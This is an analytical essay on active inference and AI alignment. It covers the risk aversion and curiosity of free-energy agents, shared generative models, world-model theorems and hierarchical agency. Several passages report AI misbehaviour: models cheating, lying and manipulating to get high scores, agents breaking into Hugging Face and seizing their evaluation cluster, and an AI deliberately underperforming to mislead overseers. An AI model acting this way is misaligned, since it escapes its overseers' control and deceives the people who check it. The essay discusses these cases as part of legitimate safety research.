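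Leventov drew a stronger conclusion in July 2022, when he equated instrumental convergence with the minimization of expected free energy. Because the theory sets no planning horizon, an AI with no fixed lifespan could keep lowering its expected free energy by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. But equating the two goes too far, since the greenhouse AI stops seeking more control once it reaches 99 in a hundred. If it has to keep the temperature right for a thousand years, though, it must also account for fuel, rivals and its own shutdown. How much power it seeks therefore depends on its preferences and its planning horizon, which the theory leaves open.

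Leventov also suggested that a capable agent might come to see itself as a free-energy minimizer, perhaps by reading the literature, and put this self-image ahead of the preferences its makers gave it. This is less convincing because, on Ramstead's version of the principle, rocks minimize free energy too, so an agent would learn very little about what to do from knowing that it does the same.

Kulveit raised a related worry with Filan. He said that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little and otherwise "basically try to make its environment more predictable". That is a goal of a sort, and it might conflict with people's interests because people are among the least predictable things in most environments.

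Active inference doesn't guarantee that an agent will satisfice. The white paper describes a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and hardly cares about anything else. A designer can therefore make an active inference agent about as single-minded as they like. Critch made the opposite complaint, that minimizing free energy poorly describes organisms that settle for good enough. Both complaints have some truth, because the same formula can produce an agent with broad tolerances or one with almost none.

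### Whether the score makes an agent cautious

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". It says that expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, which matter in uses such as robot-assisted surgery. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) attributes this risk aversion to the risk term, which penalizes plans that might lead to outcomes with a low prior preference.

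How strongly it steers away is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an AI controls a nuclear reactor, with prior preferences of 0.9 for full power, 0.1 for reduced power and one in a million for a meltdown. It can have reduced power for certain, or it can take a plan that gives full power 99 times in a hundred and a meltdown once. With no ambiguity, the safe plan scores ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. The other plan scores

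0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) = 0.19

A lower score is better, so the AI accepts a one per cent chance of a meltdown. Because the score uses logarithms, making a meltdown ten times less preferred adds only 0.023 to the risky plan's score. The designer would have to lower the preference to about 10⁻⁹⁸ before the AI chose reduced power. An expected-utility maximizer with utilities equal to ln C would also take the risk.

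The designer could get a cautious AI more easily by giving full and reduced power equal preferences of just under 0.5. The safe plan would then score 0.69 and the risky one 0.77. So whether the AI is cautious depends on its preferences, just as a utility maximizer's caution depends on its utilities. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* implies this when it claims that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. If some of those reinforcement learners are reckless, some active inference agents are too.

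Jeff Beck has proposed a safer way to choose an AI's preferences. According to the summary of his January 2026 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), he answers worries about AI going rogue by stressing that people control the objective function. They could infer a goal from the distribution of people's current actions and the resulting outcomes, then change that distribution slightly, rather than write a goal from scratch. For example, an AI told only to prevent traffic accidents might close the roads. A city could instead record its current traffic, including journey times, noise and accidents, and ask the AI for the same pattern with slightly fewer accidents.

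This is a good way to avoid omissions, since the record contains many things that nobody would think to specify. But the maximizer picture already allows that people choose the objective. Its defenders worry that people will choose badly, or that training will produce an AI with some other goal. Beck's method helps with the first problem but does much less about the second.

### Curiosity

Friston and colleagues call curiosity an "existential imperative" of intelligent systems. Since expected free energy rewards information as well as preferred outcomes, their agent balances the two, while a standard reinforcement learner only adds up reward. They also expect a truly intelligent AI to become curious about people and start asking them questions. This might make an AI safer, because one that is unsure what its users want, and is curious about it, may ask before it acts.

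Yet an agent can also impose on people to satisfy its curiosity. Suppose a robot on a hospital ward can let a patient sleep or wake her to ask a yes-or-no question. Both answers are equally likely, and the robot has no use for either. Its prior preferences are 0.4 for letting her sleep, 0.3 for waking her and hearing "yes", and 0.3 for waking her and hearing "no". A maximizer with utilities equal to ln C lets her sleep, because both other outcomes are worse. The active inference robot scores each action, and lower is better. Letting her sleep scores 0.92. Waking her scores 1.20 on preferences, minus 0.69 for the information gained, for a total of 0.51, so the robot wakes her.

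The designer can prevent this by raising the preference for sleep above 0.5. The example still counts against treating curiosity as a safeguard in itself, because the information term rewards learning about people whether or not they benefit. Curiosity would also give a capable AI with many open questions further reason to acquire resources such as instruments, energy and access to data.

### Shared models and conflicting goals

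A more ambitious claim is that agents with the same beliefs will also have the same goals. Friston and colleagues write that shared goals "emerge from shared narratives", which in turn come from shared generative models. They imagine someone in a dark room who feels a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and works out that there is an elephant. Six friends who call out what they feel reach the same conclusion much faster, provided they all know what a trunk is. A shared model helps the friends agree on the facts, but they can still disagree about what to do with the elephant if one wants to free it and another wants to sell its ivory.

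Leventov made the claim more explicit in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, a LessWrong post from April 2023. An active inference agent compares plans, each a sequence of predicted states and actions. In his view, the agent's goals are just predicted states in these plans, which it may revise at every step. He therefore thinks alignment work should focus on the generative models of people and AIs, which he divides into methodology, science and facts. If these matched, people and AIs should arrive at the same plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

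But his "methodology" includes ethics. If people and an AI already agree on ethics, it isn't surprising that they agree on many goals, but getting an AI to share human ethics is a large part of the alignment problem. If ethics is left out, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two agents can agree on the facts and still have conflicting goals, as a burglar and a homeowner can when they agree on how the locks work.

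Agents that share an ethics might still come into conflict. A commenter on the post imagined cloning an agent and putting both copies in a place with enough resources for only one, so that they would have to compete despite being identical. The reply accepted this as "a valid caveat" and said that the post should have paid more attention to game theory.

In active inference terms, identical copies of an agent have the same prior preferences, but each copy's preferences are over its own observations. If two identical robots share one charger, each prefers to observe its own battery full. They can share everything they know about the charger and still want different things. Better knowledge might make the conflict worse, since each would know exactly when the other planned to charge. To remove the conflict, a designer would have to change the robots' goals rather than their beliefs, giving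 each robot preferences about both batteries.

Friston and colleagues also argue from predictability. An agent that maximizes the evidence for its model makes its world as predictable as possible, and this works well when agents can predict each other, as conversation and traffic require. But a prison warden and the prisoners can also predict each other. An AI could make people easier to predict by understanding them or by leaving them fewer choices, and maximizing model evidence alone doesn't favour understanding them.

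*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* tries to build in concern for others by defining an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its generative model, and harm as the negative of that. The model describes how things should ideally go from the agent's point of view, so a prisoner who strongly prefers freedom counts as harmed, but one who has come to expect and accept confinement may not. An AI that used this definition could therefore raise a prisoner's well-being by changing her expectations instead of freeing her.

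Friston and colleagues say that aligning people and AI probably means avoiding some undesirable equilibria, including ones that eliminate a healthy diversity of views and ones that resemble the relationship between predators and prey. They don't claim that shared models make conflict impossible, and they leave open how to avoid these equilibria.

### Intelligence without a supreme agent

The maximizer picture often features one very powerful AI. According to Friston and colleagues, researchers and the media wrongly depict advanced AI as "singular and monolithic", like a superhuman individual. Natural intelligence is mostly collective. Slime moulds find their way across surfaces as a group, a school of fish can sense a gradient of light that no single fish could detect, and human intelligence depends on neurons cooperating. Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge in the same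 way, from a network of people and machines. Beck also favours collections of specialized systems over a single general one.

Friston has made related points in interviews. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large* (2025), he suggests intelligence has a "Goldilocks" range of sizes, somewhere between atoms and planets. In *Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, he says dense connectivity "is death" because things that all affect each other directly have no boundaries between them. If he is right, an AI with every part linked to every other could not hold together.

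Neither point rules out a dangerous AI. An AI far smaller than a planet could still outcompete humanity. Friston himself explains that the brain is so sparsely connected that neuroanatomists joke that it is empty. People can still form plans and carry them out, and a powerful AI could be sparse in the same way.

A network can also do harm without anyone in charge of it. Friston and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They reject ant colonies as a model, because most ants are replaceable copies, and argue that their network must protect people's individuality "for architectural reasons". Each person knows something that nobody else does, so the network loses knowledge if people lose their differences. This is a reason to preserve varied sources of knowledge, but it would no longer be a reason to protect people if varied AIs could supply the same knowledge more efficiently.

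Friston and colleagues' favourite example, the human body, isn't very reassuring either. Its parts work together in what they call "dynamic harmony and balance", but it also destroys billions of its own cells every day. The researchers do warn about abuses of power, and say that the harm AI can do in unequal societies calls for regulation and new social policies as well as better technology.

In August 2025, an interviewer asked Friston what is fundamentally wrong with AI systems that fail. He blamed "a failure to comply with those natural laws and principles" that govern how people work (VERSES, *Karl's Corner*, 2025). He can't mean the free-energy principle in its broadest form, because that applies to anything that persists, including a badly designed AI. If he means that engineers should copy biology, doing so might produce better machines, but they could still be harmful, as predators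 and parasites are.

### Arguments for AI risk that don't need a maximizer

Some alignment theorists have also given up the simple maximizer model. In 2018, Kulveit used predictive theories of the brain to question whether human values fit a utility function. Critch's definition of a living system allows any decision rule, and he thinks satisficing is more realistic than maximizing. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo holds in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that agency follows the same principles at every scale, so technical work on alignment can learn from the social sciences. This is close to Friston's view that one set of principles covers cells, people and societies.

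Not everyone who raises these objections has become less worried about AI risk. Kulveit draws a warning from active inference. He told Filan that a system that only predicts is unstable, and that once its outputs start to affect what it learns from, it will gradually become an agent that pulls the world in its own direction.

Paul Christiano, who worked on MIRI's early problems and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, bases his case for AI risk on how companies train AI. He argues in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalize cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He fears that an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government, which wouldn't require a supreme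 agent.

Christiano also cites as evidence a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. He says that this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, and the incident doesn't show how likely they are to disappear. But it does weaken the idea that spreading intelligence across many agents makes it safe.

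Active inference researchers don't appear to have used the incident on either side of the argument, and Friston's and Beck's statements from 2025 and January 2026 came before it. These researchers could describe the agents as having a very precise prior preference for a high score, but under that description the agents would still have had a reason to take over the cluster.

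## World models: which systems have one, and whether language models act on theirs

To plan, a system needs some way to work out what its actions will lead to. Researchers in both fields have tried to prove that any system that behaves well enough must contain a model of its world. Such a proof would help alignment theorists predict which machines can plan, and it would support active inference, which assumes that such a model exists.

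Which systems have a world model depends on the definition, and weaker definitions include more systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and programs that forecast observations and actions together, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems also use different definitions.

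### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". More than 1,700 works cite it, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of a system, S, and picks an action, R, and the two together determine an outcome, Z. A good regulator keeps the entropy of Z as low as possible and doesn't randomize needlessly. Suppose the weather is cold (0), mild (1) or hot (2), a heater has settings 0, 1 and 2, and the indoor temperature is Z = S + R. A heater that always chooses 2 − S keeps Z at exactly 2, so the entropy of Z is zero. If it sometimes chose another setting on cold days, the temperature would vary. Conant and Ashby prove that a good regulator always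 responds to the same state with the same action, and they call this rule a model of the system.

The name "model" seems fair here, because each heater setting matches one kind of weather. But if the room were deep underground, where the weather has no effect on it, a heater left at setting 1 forever would also achieve zero entropy, so by this definition it would be a model of the weather too. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial.

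A result with the lowest possible entropy can also be bad, as when a greenhouse stays at exactly −10 °C. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* made a similar objection, and added that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything. The post's author replied to a request for a practical example of the theorem by saying that it was a toy model.

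### What a rabbit has to remember

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the whole state of the system, so one that just copied its input would count as a model. He instead lets the regulator see only some evidence about the state, and judges it by expected utility rather than entropy. An optimal regulator without needless variation then responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a matching result for entropy, but notes that both results are only about behaviour. The regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior, but a lookup table could act the same way without calculating anything.

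Wentworth's final version does apply to the inside of the regulator. The regulator first receives evidence and stores some of it in memory. Later it learns which decision it faces and must choose using only that memory and the new information.

In the earlier example, a rustle raises the probability of a fox to 0.5 and silence lowers it to about 0.06. Suppose the rabbit hears one or the other at dawn and finds a patch of grass at noon. Eating the grass is worth v, but the rabbit loses 1 if it goes out when the fox is near, so it should go out if v is greater than the probability of a fox. If every patch is worth 0.9, it should always go out and needn't remember anything. If some patches are worth 0.3, it has to remember which sound it heard. If v can be anything between 0 and 1, then for any two different probabilities of a fox, some patch has a value between them, and the rabbit should go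 out at the lower probability but not at the higher one. Its memory must therefore distinguish between all the probabilities that the evidence could have led to.

Wentworth also requires the memory to hold as little information as possible. If a rustle and a magpie's alarm call both raise the probability of a fox to 0.5, the rabbit must not remember which one it heard. Each possible memory then corresponds to exactly one posterior, and in this sense the memory is a model.

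Few brains or neural networks store the bare minimum, but the theorem changes little without this condition. We could still work out the posterior from the rabbit's memory, which might also contain other things. The assumption of perfect decisions matters more, because a rabbit that only needs to choose almost as well as possible can treat 0.50 and 0.51 as the same.

### Beliefs that depend on the observer

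The free-energy principle attributes beliefs to a system's internal states whether or not the system makes good decisions. Biehl questioned in an earlier critique whether those beliefs belong to the internal states. Biehl, Baltieri and two colleagues have since studied the conditions an assignment of beliefs must satisfy to be consistent.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, start from control theory. The internal model principle says, roughly, that a controller can keep cancelling a disturbance only if it contains a model of whatever produces the disturbance. Suppose a farm gate should open at six in the morning and six in the evening. Its timer has a twelve-hour dial, corrects itself if the gate opens at the wrong time, and otherwise just runs. Let μ(x) be the dial position that goes with hour x. The dial models the day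 because

μ(next hour after x) = next position after μ(x)

Baltieri and colleagues read this map backwards. When the dial is at three, the time is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m., so we can interpret the timer as believing that it is one of the two. An hour later the dial is at four, and the belief has correctly changed to "4 a.m. or 4 p.m." They prove that control theory's models always support such an interpretation, at least for systems that run without input. These beliefs are simple, because no two of them overlap and the timer doesn't learn from observations.

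The principle also needs strong assumptions. One is that the controller stops responding to what it controls once everything is on target. A heating system in a draughty house breaks it because it has to respond to every gust. Another is that each state of the environment corresponds to only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. Without this second assumption, they show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

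*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs neither assumption. Its regulator has to keep itself and its surroundings within a set of good states, in a world that changes in discrete steps, without randomness. Suppose a fox repeatedly moves from far away from a rabbit to approaching to near, then back to far away. It rustles only as it moves from approaching to near. The rabbit enters its burrow after a rustle and comes out after silence. The only bad state is the rabbit being outside while the fox is near. If the rabbit starts outside with the fox far away, the pair cycles through three states: outside and far, outside and approaching, inside and near. All three are good, so the rabbit is a good regulator.

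An observer can use this list, R, to assign beliefs to the rabbit:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Here x is the rabbit's state and y is the fox's. A rabbit outside believes the fox is far or approaching, and a rabbit inside believes the fox is near. If the rabbit is outside and hears a rustle, it goes in and its belief changes to "near", which is correct. If it hears nothing, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the fox is approaching, but the rabbit's belief stays at "far or approaching". Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, but a belief may not rule out anything that the previous belief and the evidence leave possible.

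They prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it consistent beliefs under which it always meets its goal. But more than one assignment may work. The rabbit would also be safe if it began in its burrow with the fox far away or approaching. If the observer adds these two combinations to R, the beliefs assigned to a rabbit in its burrow no longer include any idea of where the fox is, even though the rabbit itself hasn't changed.

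The assigned model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. This approach answers the thermostat objection by granting that every good regulator has a model, but it makes having a model much less impressive. The approach also leaves alignment theorists with several equally valid answers to the question of what an AI believes. Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible interpretation at once, or finding a way to score them.

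Their work grew partly out of an attempt to remove the approximations from Friston's 2019 account and "understand what it's really saying". The map ψ resembles the one Friston uses to assign beliefs, but they don't know whether the two are precisely related.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers agents that are competent at many goals instead of one. The world has finitely many states, and taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.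 An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

Their method recovers the probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens seven times in ten. We tell it to push ten times and let it aim for either at most r openings or more than r. The goal is written so that the robot's first action shows which it has chosen. When r is 6, a perfect robot aims for more than six openings, which has probability 0.65. When r is 7, it switches to aiming for at most seven, which has probability 0.62. This switch alone implies that each push opens the door with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range. Repeating the process for every state and action gives a full model of how the world responds.

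If the true probability of a transition is P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticky door, this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that does only half as well as possible reveals an accurate model of the world through its behavior, if it can pursue long enough goals. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents tested failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The average error in the models recovered from them still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

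An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. To open the door now, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

This helps to explain why people disagree about whether thermostats need models. Wentworth's rabbit needs one because it might find any patch of grass, and the robot needs one because somebody might give it any goal. A thermostat has only one job, as does a doorstop, which works by staying still.

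Richens and colleagues say their result gives "strong theoretical justification" to theories that assume world models, including active inference. That is fair for animals that can pursue many long-term goals. But the result doesn't support the free-energy principle's claim about everything that persists, because a system can persist without being able to pursue such goals. It also doesn't favour minimizing free energy over any other way of choosing actions.

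The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds more widely. The proof also allows large relative errors about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 100 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An AI could therefore be very competent at running a chemical plant without knowing whether a valve fails once in a thousand uses or never.

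Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract models from capable AIs and use them to check plans. But the method relies on the agent trying its best at every goal, and an AI that deliberately chose badly could lead its overseers to extract a false model. Scale is also a problem, since even the simulated world has 2,000 transition probabilities. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information needed to recover a model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

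### What a text predictor keeps track of

A language model learns to predict the next word, so it isn't obvious that any theorem about goals applies to it. Adam Shai and colleagues studied this experimentally in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on strings of symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor of these strings would assign a probability to each hidden state and update the probabilities after every symbol. Three probabilities that sum to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the ideal predictor's points form a fractal. They found that a linear map from the transformers' internal activity reproduced the fractal.

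In another test, the network's activity differed between beliefs that gave the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Wentworth's argument may explain why this would be useful. A rustle might be equally likely in the next minute after either of two series of sounds, while the two series imply different things about the next hour. A rabbit that must keep predicting should therefore distinguish between them.

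These networks were tiny, and the researchers knew the true hidden process, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Richens and colleagues warn that when researchers train a program to find a world model in a network, part of that model may be in the program instead of the network. This is less of a worry for a linear map, which can do little by itself. But a belief about where a text came from is not a model of what will happen if the network writes something.

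### The second cave

The influential 2022 LessWrong essay "Simulators" described language models as systems that imitate whatever process might have produced a text, without having goals of their own. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) compared this view with active inference and adapted Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the outside world. In their version, OpenAI's language model GPT is in a second cave, where it can only listen to the prisoners in the first and predict their next word. Over time, more of the conversations mention GPT and more of the words are GPT's own, which it might eventually notice.

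Kulveit and Hadshar mainly argued that GPT already acts. It has no body, but it operates in a world of text and changes that world by writing. They called this "borderline obvious", but were only moderately confident that GPT differed from an active inference system mainly in not yet being able to perceive the effects of its actions. In a comment on their post, janus, who wrote "Simulators", agreed with the comparison and said they had not known about active inference when writing the essay.

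In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, a workshop paper from later in 2023, Kulveit gave reasons why the loop between action and perception might close. He expected that this could make models more self-aware and give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

The loop can make text more predictable even if the model has no such drive. Suppose people write "colour" 60% of the time and "color" 40%, and a model always writes the more common spelling. If the model writes half of the text used to train its successor, "colour" will make up 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80% of the uses of the word in that text. The average uncertainty about the spelling falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. If the model used each spelling as often as people do, the uncertainty would stay at 0.97 bits.

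Active inference researchers could describe this as action that reduces surprise, but an alignment theorist would ask whether the model would find another way to make text predictable if someone blocked this one. Ordinary training on text provides little incentive to do so, because it adjusts the model to fit existing text and doesn't reward it for making future text easier to predict. Kulveit's drive would need another source, such as developers repeatedly keeping the models with the lowest error on text that those models had influenced.

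### Passive models and agents with tools

In *Generating Meaning: Active Inference and the Scope and Limits of Passive AI* (2024), the active inference researchers Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Friston and two colleagues argued that generative AI lacks the basis for genuine understanding because it learns passively from data that others have collected. In their view, living things learn their models by acting, and have to predict and control what their actions make them sense. For example, a rabbit that isn't sure what is behind a bush can move and look again.

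Acting provides information that watching may not. A barometer falls before a storm, but records of the two don't show whether the barometer causes the storm. Someone can soon find out by moving the needle by hand. But people write down the results of their experiments, so a language model can learn from text that moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. The argument for learning by acting is therefore most convincing for things that people know how to do but have never described.

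Kulveit and Pezzulo's group largely agreed on the facts about the language models of 2023. They disagreed about how much the gap mattered and how long it would last, and Kulveit and Hadshar have turned out to be right about how long it would last. An AI agent that writes software now runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could not have taken over a cluster without observing the effects of their actions. In robotics, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes "world-action models", in which predicting the world and acting in it are not clearly separate.

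Active inference separates slow learning, which changes the generative model, from fast inference, which changes beliefs about the present situation. One objection is that an agent's trained parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn from its actions as an animal does. But an agent that reads an error message and revises its plan is doing fast inference, and the experiments on small transformers show that a network can update its beliefs without changing its parameters.

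None of this confirms Kulveit's prediction of a drive towards predictability. Training that rewards high scores, Christiano's main worry, could make a system pursue goals even if it had no drive to reduce prediction error.

Pezzulo and colleagues can still argue that an animal's model serves to keep it alive, while a software agent has nothing comparable at stake. This difference may affect whether the agent understands what it is doing, but it matters less for whether the agent can carry out a dangerous plan, because Richens and colleagues' proof depends on how well an agent achieves its goals, not on what it has at stake.

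## Agents made of agents

A firm can pursue a goal that few of its employees care about, and a person can want both to finish a report and to go to bed. In each case an agent seems to contain smaller agents with their own goals, which alignment theorists call hierarchical agency. They study it because an AI that tries to do what people want has to cope with people who want several things at once, and because many AIs may work in groups. Active inference researchers have another reason to study it, since they claim that the free-energy principle holds at every scale.

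### A mind with several parts

Kulveit brought the idea from active inference to alignment in 2018. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, he guesses that a mind runs many subprograms, each of which tracks one variable, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the actual value differs. He thinks a utility function may describe these subprograms better than it describes the whole person, whose behaviour results from the subprograms interacting.

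Suppose part of a woman wants to work and part wants to rest. Each part gains by taking more of her attention, so she spends the evening half-working in front of a screen, which suits neither. An AI that inferred her goals from her behaviour would conclude that she likes half-working.

Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem. "Do you want to keep your promise?" appeals to one part and "Are you tired?" to the other, so the AI could get either answer by choosing its question. Kulveit also considers an AI that models the whole mind, including the way its parts settle disputes. But as the model becomes more powerful, some parts may gain more than others, and their disputes may end differently. Another option is to define an aligned AI as one that tries to do what the person wants. The AI would then have to decide which part counts as the person, and there may be several self-consistent answers.

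He also suspects that many proposals rely only on the conscious part of the mind, which spends much of its effort explaining behaviour to other people and may mostly repeat social norms. Some of a person's wishes may be guesses about what her friends want. If so, an AI might learn more from watching five close friends together than from studying one of them alone.

Demski agreed that human values are hard to infer but didn't see how active inference supported the argument. He reasoned that if minimizing free energy makes even clumps of matter behave like agents, a mind with many parts should also behave like one agent. He added that a mind made of utility maximizers would be good news, because an AI could look for a fair way to divide things among them.

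Kulveit replied that the conflict is between special priors that evolution built in, such as "not being hungry". He gave a probability of 0.6 that active inference is a basic design mechanism of the brain, 0.8 that his own hypothesis about parts is right, and only 0.1 that Friston's account fully explains motivation. He guessed that a purist would see his parts as nothing but competing predictive models. So the conflict that makes values hard to learn is largely Kulveit's addition to the theory. Demski's good news also depends on a definition of fair division, which neither theory provides.

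### What a theory would have to express

Kulveit made a more ambitious case in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue in which he explains to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that alignment lacks a good mathematical account of agents within agents. He compares this to thinking about conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of the subject. He told Filan that game theory works well for two firms, but that nothing comparable covers a firm and its own employees.

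He borrows his test for agents from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system counts as an agent if we can describe it briefly and usefully by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A firm often passes, while a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't.

Kulveit wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level, so that a firm and an employee are both agents. Voting theory doesn't do this, because it combines agents into a decision or a contract rather than another agent. The objects also need beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a firm's goal of making its staff more loyal. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe actions but not goals. Markets come closer, since traders and prices influence each other, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too narrow a way for parts to interact.

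The hardest requirement is to detect when a whole harms its parts. Kulveit's example is a cult whose members approve of everything it does. Their utility functions match the cult's aims, so comparing them would show perfect agreement, yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members become able to do more. Parts can also harm the whole, as when cancer cells stop cooperating with the body. Kulveit wants a definition of "kindness" precise enough to specify how a whole should treat its parts.

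A commenter asked whether aligning whatever is at the top of the hierarchy would be enough. Kulveit answered that the larger agent may be weaker than its members, as with a university's tea appreciation society. The same commenter doubted that one formalism would be enough, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining partial tools. That doubt is reasonable, because Kulveit has listed requirements but has not yet offered a theory that meets them. He considers active inference a promising place to start. It expresses almost everything as beliefs, and in its versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control run both up and down the hierarchy.

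### Blankets inside blankets

Active inference already has an account of how agents combine. De Vries gives a recent version, based on work by Friston and others. Suppose two rabbits feed back to back, each watching half of a field and thumping the ground if it sees a fox. De Vries would divide each rabbit's Markov blanket into a part that faces outward (the eyes that watch the field and the legs that run across it) and a part that faces inward, towards the other rabbit (the foot that thumps and the ears that hear the thump).

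The outward-facing parts of both rabbits together form the pair's blanket. Everything else is the pair's interior, including both brains, the thumping feet, the ears and the ground that carries the vibration. Researchers call the result a "blanket of blankets".

De Vries sets three conditions for the pair to count as one active inference agent:

- The rabbits affect each other only through their blankets and the surroundings they share.
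- Each rabbit's own inference runs faster than the influence between rabbits, so that a modeller can replace the fast activity with its average.
- The pair as a whole has a steady state.

If all three hold, the pair drifts towards its more probable configurations as a single rabbit does, and we can read its interior as inferring what is in the field. The same step could then combine pairs into a warren. This appeals to engineers because one method would serve for both the parts and the whole. De Vries also argues that averaging makes large agents respond more predictably. If 100 members make independent errors of the same size, the typical error in their average is a tenth as large. But errors often spread between members, as when one rabbit's false alarm sends the whole warren underground.

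The rabbits may not even meet the conditions, because a thump works too quickly to satisfy the second one. Critics also object that few systems have exact blankets, and this applies to larger agents as well as single ones.

For Kulveit's purposes, though, the conditions have a bigger gap, because they specify when a whole exists but not how it treats its parts. A pair of rabbits in which one always watches while the other always eats can meet them as well as a pair that takes turns. So can a cult, if its members influence each other through speech, its doctrine changes more slowly than their thoughts, and it lasts. Each member's free energy doesn't reveal the harm either, because a member who has come to prefer obedience is like the prisoner described earlier, who has come to accept confinement.

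### Two agents looking for food

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated the link between a group and its members. Two agents on a ring of 60 cells want to reach food, but neither knows its own position. At each step, an agent receives a yes-or-no chemical signal, with "yes" more likely near the centre of the environment. It also sees how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved. It then stays put or moves one cell, choosing the action that brings its beliefs about its position closest to its desired beliefs, and uses its senses to update where it believes it is.

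At the best spot, the strong agent detects the chemical with probability 0.99 and the weak agent with probability 0.05. Each has two equally desirable targets, one shared and one its own.

Kaufmann and colleagues varied two abilities. The first was theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else believes and wants. With it, the weak agent assumes that its partner is heading for something the partner desires, works out where the partner must be, and so learns about its own position. The second was goal alignment, which they defined by

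desired position = shared target + (1 − γ) × private target

An agent gives both targets equal weight when γ = 0 and has no private target when γ = 1. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times, three times starting from each cell.

| | Private targets kept | Private targets removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent ignores its partner | Weak agent does badly; both agents split their efforts between targets | Group improves; weak agent does worse than if it learned from its partner |
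| Weak agent learns from its partner | Weak agent improves; group doesn't | Both improve, and the group does best |

In a typical run with both abilities, the strong agent located itself within about 50 steps and settled on the food. The weak one wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's behaviour and followed.

Kaufmann and colleagues score the group by imagining many copies of the pair. They treat all the agents' positions as the internal states of one large system and the food sources as what it senses. The system's free energy is low when the agents are near the food. But each pair lives in a separate environment, so most agents in the system never meet. The researchers also left the system's own actions undefined, so it perceives, in their sense, but doesn't act.

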